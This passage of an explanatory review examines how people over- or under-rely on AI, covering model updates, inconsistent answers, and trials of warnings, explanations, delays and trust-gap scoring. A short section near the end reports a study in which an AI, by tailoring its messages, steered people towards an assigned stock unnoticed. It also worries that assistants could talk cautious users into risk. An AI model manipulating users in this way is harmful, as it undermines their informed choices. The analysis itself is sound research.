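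Companies also replace models on purpose. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash during 2026 and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which prevented the researchers from testing the older model. The replacement may well have been better, but a user who had learned where the old model tended to fail could no longer assume that the new one failed in the same places.

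AI companies release new models often. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from leading companies for their November 2026 paper, and none was more than about four months old. Someone who always uses the latest model may therefore have only a few months to learn its strengths and weaknesses.

### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues studied how a language model's answers can vary even when nobody changes the model. It can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Their test, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

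The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then worked out how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers. The same five models would do this 86% of the time on average. Across all 18 models, the chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right was 8 to 80 percentage points higher than the chance of getting all 16 right.

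The errors must be concentrated in certain families. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), far less than the observed 86%. A model that was perfect on 86% of families and 79% accurate on the rest would produce roughly the observed figures. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from problems with visual perception.

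The earlier calculations about runs of bad luck assumed that errors are independent. When errors are concentrated in certain kinds of task, a change in the work can look like a change in the AI, as when the clerk's suppliers start sending blurred scans. If she stops using the AI altogether, she loses its help with any invoices that are still clear, but if she keeps one estimate of the AI's accuracy for all invoices, she will trust it too much with the blurred ones.

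The exam does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier set had got wrong, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. Human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right without help, so on a single try the best models were probably at least as accurate as a typical person. A user may still lose more trust when an AI miscounts mugs than when it makes an error she could have made herself, especially if she believes a machine should be perfect or not used at all.

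### Using AI more and verifying it less confidently

To learn from an AI's errors, people also have to recognise them. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first survey to 22 of 23 in the last. By then everyone surveyed used ChatGPT, and the most common way of working was to think about a problem, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then process the answer further.

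In each survey, participants solved four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem. They said whether they would consult ChatGPT and, if they used it, whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. Over the six months, people became less confident that they could prove answers to the harder problems but remained highly confident that the answers were correct. On the hardest problem, belief that the answer was right exceeded the share of right answers by 35 percentage points.

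If the pattern is real, it leads to over-reliance just as the clerk's unchecked batches do, because a person who can't recognise errors will count most of them as successes.

The study is too small to establish the pattern, though. Some people left between surveys and others joined, which may account for part of any change in the results. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The 35-point gap may compare different groups, because only people who had used ChatGPT said whether they believed the solution, while the share of right answers seems to include everyone's. Hümmer and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8% on the hardest. The first three figures correspond to whole numbers of people out of 21 and the last to 11 out of 23, so they may not describe the same participants.

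The researchers scored the answers people submitted but not the answers ChatGPT gave, so a wrong answer could have come from following bad advice, rejecting good advice or not asking ChatGPT at all. Only the first of these is over-reliance.

### Connecting attitude to risk with records of use

Neither Anthropic's account nor Hümmer and colleagues' description of their questions includes a measure of users' willingness to take risks. Zhang and colleagues and Borwein and colleagues measured it but have no record of what their respondents did with an AI. We can't combine the two kinds of evidence because they come from different people.

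A fault like the one at Anthropic could provide the missing test if some users had answered a few lottery questions beforehand. Researchers could then see whether cautious users whose requests went to the wrong server stopped sending them sooner than bold users did, and whether they took longer to return after the repair.

Heavy users are more likely to encounter a fault, which would complicate the comparison. If 2% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 5 requests has about a 10% chance of being affected, and someone who sends 50 has about a 64% chance. Cautious people may also send fewer requests, so researchers would have to compare people with similar earlier use. They would also need to know whether the answers were right, but Anthropic says its privacy controls limit when its engineers can look at users' conversations.

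A survey of current users after the fault would be easier to run but could mislead. If most cautious users had already stopped using the AI, those who remained would be mostly bold, and the few cautious ones would be unusually loyal. Researchers might then find no link between risk propensity and reliance, even though attitude to risk had determined who left.

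## Trials of ways to correct over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose the invoice clerk keeps following an AI whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%. Her employer could tell her the new figure, which would correct her belief. The software company could stop refunding losses from the AI's mistakes, which would raise her reliance threshold. Or the software could make her wait ten seconds before accepting each mark. The wait gives her no new information and doesn't change her threshold, so it helps only if she can spot errors by looking longer.

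An attempt to correct someone's reliance on an AI can fail because it addresses the wrong cause. For example, displaying the AI's accuracy will not change the mind of a cautious clerk who already knows it. Researchers have mostly tried to change people's beliefs or make them decide more slowly, and have seldom asked whether a person's reliance came from a mistaken belief or from their attitude to risk.

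### Warnings when accuracy changes

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people look for potholes in road images from a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could inspect the image themselves or leave it to the drone, whose accuracy fell from 90% to 50% when a thunderstorm began. An indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. Participants were right in 80% to 90% of their own inspections, so they should have stopped relying on the drone during the storm.

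People who received no warning inspected 15% of the images themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other groups, the software warned people if they chose the drone in the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. With the written warning "This choice might not be a good idea", the share of images people inspected themselves rose from 17% to 63%. A red triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone had smaller effects, and none was clearly better than no warning.

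The written warning amounts to advice about which button to press. Participants could follow it without changing their estimate of the drone's accuracy, and the researchers didn't ask for that estimate. People who got the written warning classified 72% of the storm images correctly, compared with 60% for those who got no warning, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. The analysis left out 78 of the 194 participants because they steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

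*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a companion experiment that changed the drone's accuracy twice for each of 70 people. The table shows how often they inspected images themselves.

| Drone's accuracy | No warning | Written warning |
|---|---|---|
| 88%, then 50%, then 88% | 23%, 28%, 26% | 19%, 50%, 22% |
| 50%, then 88%, then 50% | 46%, 32%, 63% | 45%, 22%, 71% |

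The top row supports the earlier result, since only people with warnings reacted to the storm. The bottom row is weaker evidence that warnings also correct under-reliance. When the drone improved, manual inspections fell by 14 points without warnings and by 23 points with them, but the groups were so small that this nine-point gap could easily be chance. When the drone then got worse, even people without warnings responded strongly. They had already been through one storm, so they may have learned what the indicator meant.

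Such a warning requires software that can detect when the AI has become less accurate than its user. The researchers knew when this happened because they had programmed the storm. In 2025, Anthropic took weeks to find the faults that had made Claude's answers worse, and a rule of this kind would have given no warning until Anthropic found them.

Frequent warnings can also burden people. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring information can add to people's workload, which is one reason to show it selectively. The method in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) tries to predict whether a cue will help before showing it.

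### Telling people that an AI misjudges itself

A company could warn users when an AI's stated confidence is too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 252 people who judged whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants classified ten photos to get used to the AI, rated their trust in it, then classified 30 more without feedback.

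In the first experiment, participants had to judge the AI unaided. In the second, they read beforehand whether its confidence was too low, about right or too high. They also learned whether each of their first ten answers was correct, and then how accurate they and the AI had been. The table shows the results for the overconfident AI.

| | No support | Statement and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the AI was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
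| Trust in its predictions (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 41% | 32% |
| Did not switch to the AI's answer when it was right | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy gained by seeing its advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The support reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and the small difference in accuracy could be chance. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photos, so a small rise in the rejection of correct advice could cancel a larger fall in the use of wrong advice. (The 73% and 80% look very high because they seem to include photos on which people had already picked the AI's answer.)

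People using the underconfident AI read that such an AI might report 70% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, which is a reason to follow it more. With this support, 76% recognised the underconfidence, up from 29%, but trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, and people used its correct advice about as rarely as before. They seem to have concluded that because the AI's confidence was inaccurate, its judgements of the photos were too.

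Feedback alone probably didn't lower trust, because people whose AI had accurate confidence also received feedback and trusted the AI about as much as those who received none. But the support combined several kinds of information, and the researchers ran the two experiments one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random, so the study can't isolate the effect of the statement. It still suggests that correcting one belief can make another less accurate, much as Pareek and colleagues' "model update" message raised trust too far.

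### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people different help depending on how much they trusted the AI at that moment. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person did 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

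Without extra help, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore set two triggers:

- When trust was below 5, the AI added three or four sentences in support of its answer.
- When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong.

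When trust was low, supporting explanations cut under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI, and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations cut over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing everyone the explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Explanations triggered by low or high trust also helped on science questions when a real language model, Llama 3.1, replaced the simulated AI. Under-reliance at low trust was 44% with them and 65% without, and over-reliance at high trust was 42% with them and 56% without.

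These explanations give people evidence about one answer, but they don't show how accurate the AI is overall or change the payoffs. The researchers also tried delays that added no evidence. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" had little effect. The message was untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning.

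The size of the benefits is uncertain. Each group had 20 or 30 people, and only some of them reported very low or very high trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated rates person by person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust decisions to count. An explanation can also change a person's trust, which affects who counts as having low trust on later problems. The people in the low-trust comparisons may therefore have differed between groups in ways other than the help they received.

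The method also depends on people reporting their trust. Asking didn't seem to alter their behaviour, since people switched to the AI's answer in about half of disagreements whether or not the researchers asked. But few people would rate their trust after every invoice, so the researchers tried to infer it from the record of each session. Estimates from one method, a delta rule, correlated 0.43 with people's own ratings and so accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. The best of the five methods reached 0.51, and none was good at identifying moments of very low or very high trust.

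A more basic problem would arise if the AI's accuracy changed, which it did not in these experiments. A trust rating of 7 would not trigger an intervention, even if the AI's accuracy had just dropped from 90% to 50%. A rating of 9 would prompt the user to doubt the AI, even if the AI deserved that much trust. The researchers acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest comparing trust with the AI's trustworthiness.

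### Comparing a person's score with a machine's

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to make this comparison. CRiDiT stands for Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust. Its software gives the user and the machine a score each, from 0 to 1, and calculates

gap = human score − machine score.

If the gap is larger than a threshold, the software records over-trust. If it is equally far below zero, the software records under-trust.

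The human score starts from a questionnaire about trust in AI, aversion to risk, concern for privacy and the task at hand. The software converts each answer from a 1-to-7 scale to a number between 0 and 1 and averages the results. During the session, the score depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's responses, and a little on ratings such as how reliable they seem. The machine score starts at 0.925, the language model's result on the general test MMLU. A hidden observer then raises or lowers it by recording good and bad events, including faults that the observer has planted.

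Fifteen people tried the system, five each on hiring, financial and legal tasks, and produced 144 logged steps. The designers set the thresholds at 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for law so that the software would react sooner where the risk was higher.

The parts of the design that dealt with risk did not work as intended. The software failed to reverse the answers about risk aversion before averaging them, so more cautious people started with higher trust scores. It also calculated a personal threshold for each user from the questionnaire, but the researchers applied the fixed thresholds throughout. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold, but the gap exceeded it on only 64% of steps, compared with 82% for the financial tasks, because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller. The trial therefore can't show whether adapting to a person's attitude to risk helps.

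The remedies also had mixed results. On over-trust steps, the chatbot displayed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." When this warning was the only remedy, the human score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps (81%). The score also stayed the same on 19 of 29 steps (66%) that counted as well calibrated, where the software showed no warning. So there is no sign that the warning changed the score. It might still have made people read more carefully, since someone who checks a response and finds it sound has no reason to lower her trust.

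It is odd that so many scores stayed unchanged, because the published formula counts every acceptance and rejection so far, and each new one should shift the score at least slightly. Either people gave no verdict on many steps or the program did not quite follow the formula.

The observer could also send the language model an extra prompt to correct or explain a response. The design called for explanations in cases of over-trust. In the logs, explanations that added background information narrowed the gap on only one of four over-trust steps, while corrections narrowed it on all six. Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should use corrections for over-trust.

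Corrections narrowed the gap between the human and machine scores by raising the machine score, because the observer recorded each correction as good evidence about the system. The narrower gap therefore doesn't show that corrections make people less trusting, and on three of the six steps the human score rose too. Suppose a user's score is 0.80 and the machine's is 0.60. A correction that raises them to 0.82 and 0.76 shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.06. The record of a legal session would no longer show over-trust, even though the user trusts the chatbot more. If the correction fixed one answer but left the next just as likely to be wrong, she is worse off than she appears from the scores. The observer also chose when to intervene, so the difference between corrections and explanations may reflect the situations in which each was used.

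### Whether a score gap can stand for calibration

*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* defines calibrated trust by the difference between two numbers. That difference measures calibration only if both numbers are on the same scale and the second one measures the system's performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* makes the related point that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs.

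CRiDiT's scores don't meet either condition. A result of 0.925 on a general test is not the chance that the chatbot will read an employment contract correctly, and an average questionnaire answer of 0.66 doesn't mean that someone expects it to be right 66% of the time. All 15 sessions were therefore classed as "under-trust" before anyone had used the chatbot, even though participants said they were fairly inclined to trust it.

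The timing of the updates also created false alarms, because the observer lowered the machine score before the user had seen the faulty response. In one legal session, a planted fault cut the machine score from 0.73 to 0.49 while the human score stayed at 0.88, a gap of 0.38. The user then saw the fault, and her score fell to 0.65 at the next step. The gap appears in the log as a large episode of over-trust, but she could not have reacted sooner.

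A better measure would be to ask users how likely the next answer is to be right, as Strickland and colleagues did, and compare their estimates with checked answers. Small gaps between the two could still be due to chance. If an AI gets 70 of 100 checked answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 61% to 79%. That uncertainty is larger than any of CRiDiT's thresholds, and CRiDiT's sessions averaged fewer than ten steps.

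Even a perfect measure of calibration would not determine who should rely on the AI. CRiDiT's threshold sets how much miscalibration the software allows, not how accurate a person requires the AI to be, so two perfectly calibrated clerks may still have good reason to make different choices about whether to rely on it.

### Should help respect caution or correct it?

A cautious person may refuse an AI that would earn her more on average, and this can be the best choice by her own values. That is a reason for an assistant to leave her alone rather than try to change her mind. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their warning software could account for this by comparing the expected utility of relying on the machine with that of working alone, instead of comparing the machine's accuracy with the person's. They leave open how to find out how much each person values success and failure.

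In the earlier choice between an AI and a sure 60 points, software following this rule would warn the person with square-root utility to stop relying on the AI once its accuracy fell below 77.5%, but would warn the risk-neutral person only below 60%. If the accuracy were 70%, giving both people the same advice would be wrong for one of them. In Srinivasan and Thomason's tasks, a right answer earned the same reward whether it came from the person or the AI, so there would be no reason for the software to treat the two people differently.

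The case for correcting a user's caution is strongest when someone else bears the loss. The clerk is spending her employer's money, and a company that pays thousands of invoices can judge an AI by its average results. If she rejects a good AI because a single mistake would upset her, the company bears the cost. A doctor's attitude to risk likewise affects patients who may not share it. Srinivasan and Thomason propose a utility function that weighs over-reliance against under-reliance, and note that a company selling an assistant to clinicians may worry more about over-reliance because it could be liable. The seller, the doctor and the patient could each want different weights, so somebody has to decide whose weights the software uses.

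A person who seems cautious may simply be mistaken about how bad an error would be, and correcting that belief doesn't override their preferences. But software that records only refusals can't distinguish caution from a mistaken belief. A questionnaire might not help much either, since people's answers agree poorly with their choices in lotteries. CRiDiT's scoring error points to another risk, which is that software that scores caution in reverse would give cautious people the help meant for risk-takers, and vice versa.

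Knowing a person's attitude to risk also makes it easier to influence their choices. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people ranked three comparable stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. When the AI tailored what it said to the person's circumstances, people moved their rankings towards the stock it had been assigned to recommend. They felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. The stocks were about equally good, so this was not over-reliance in the usual sense. But the result suggests that trust ratings could fail to detect an assistant that talks cautious people into taking more risk. Li and colleagues similarly worry that adjusting an AI's stated confidence to suit each user's trust could lead people into choices that harm them.

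Software can respect a person's caution and still keep her informed. If it stops offering the AI's help whenever she seems wary, she may never see the AI improve and so avoid it for good, which is known as the hot stove effect. The software could instead show her how the AI would have done on the cases she handled herself, and let her choose how accurate it must be before she hears about it again. When someone else bears the loss, that person or organisation could set that level instead.
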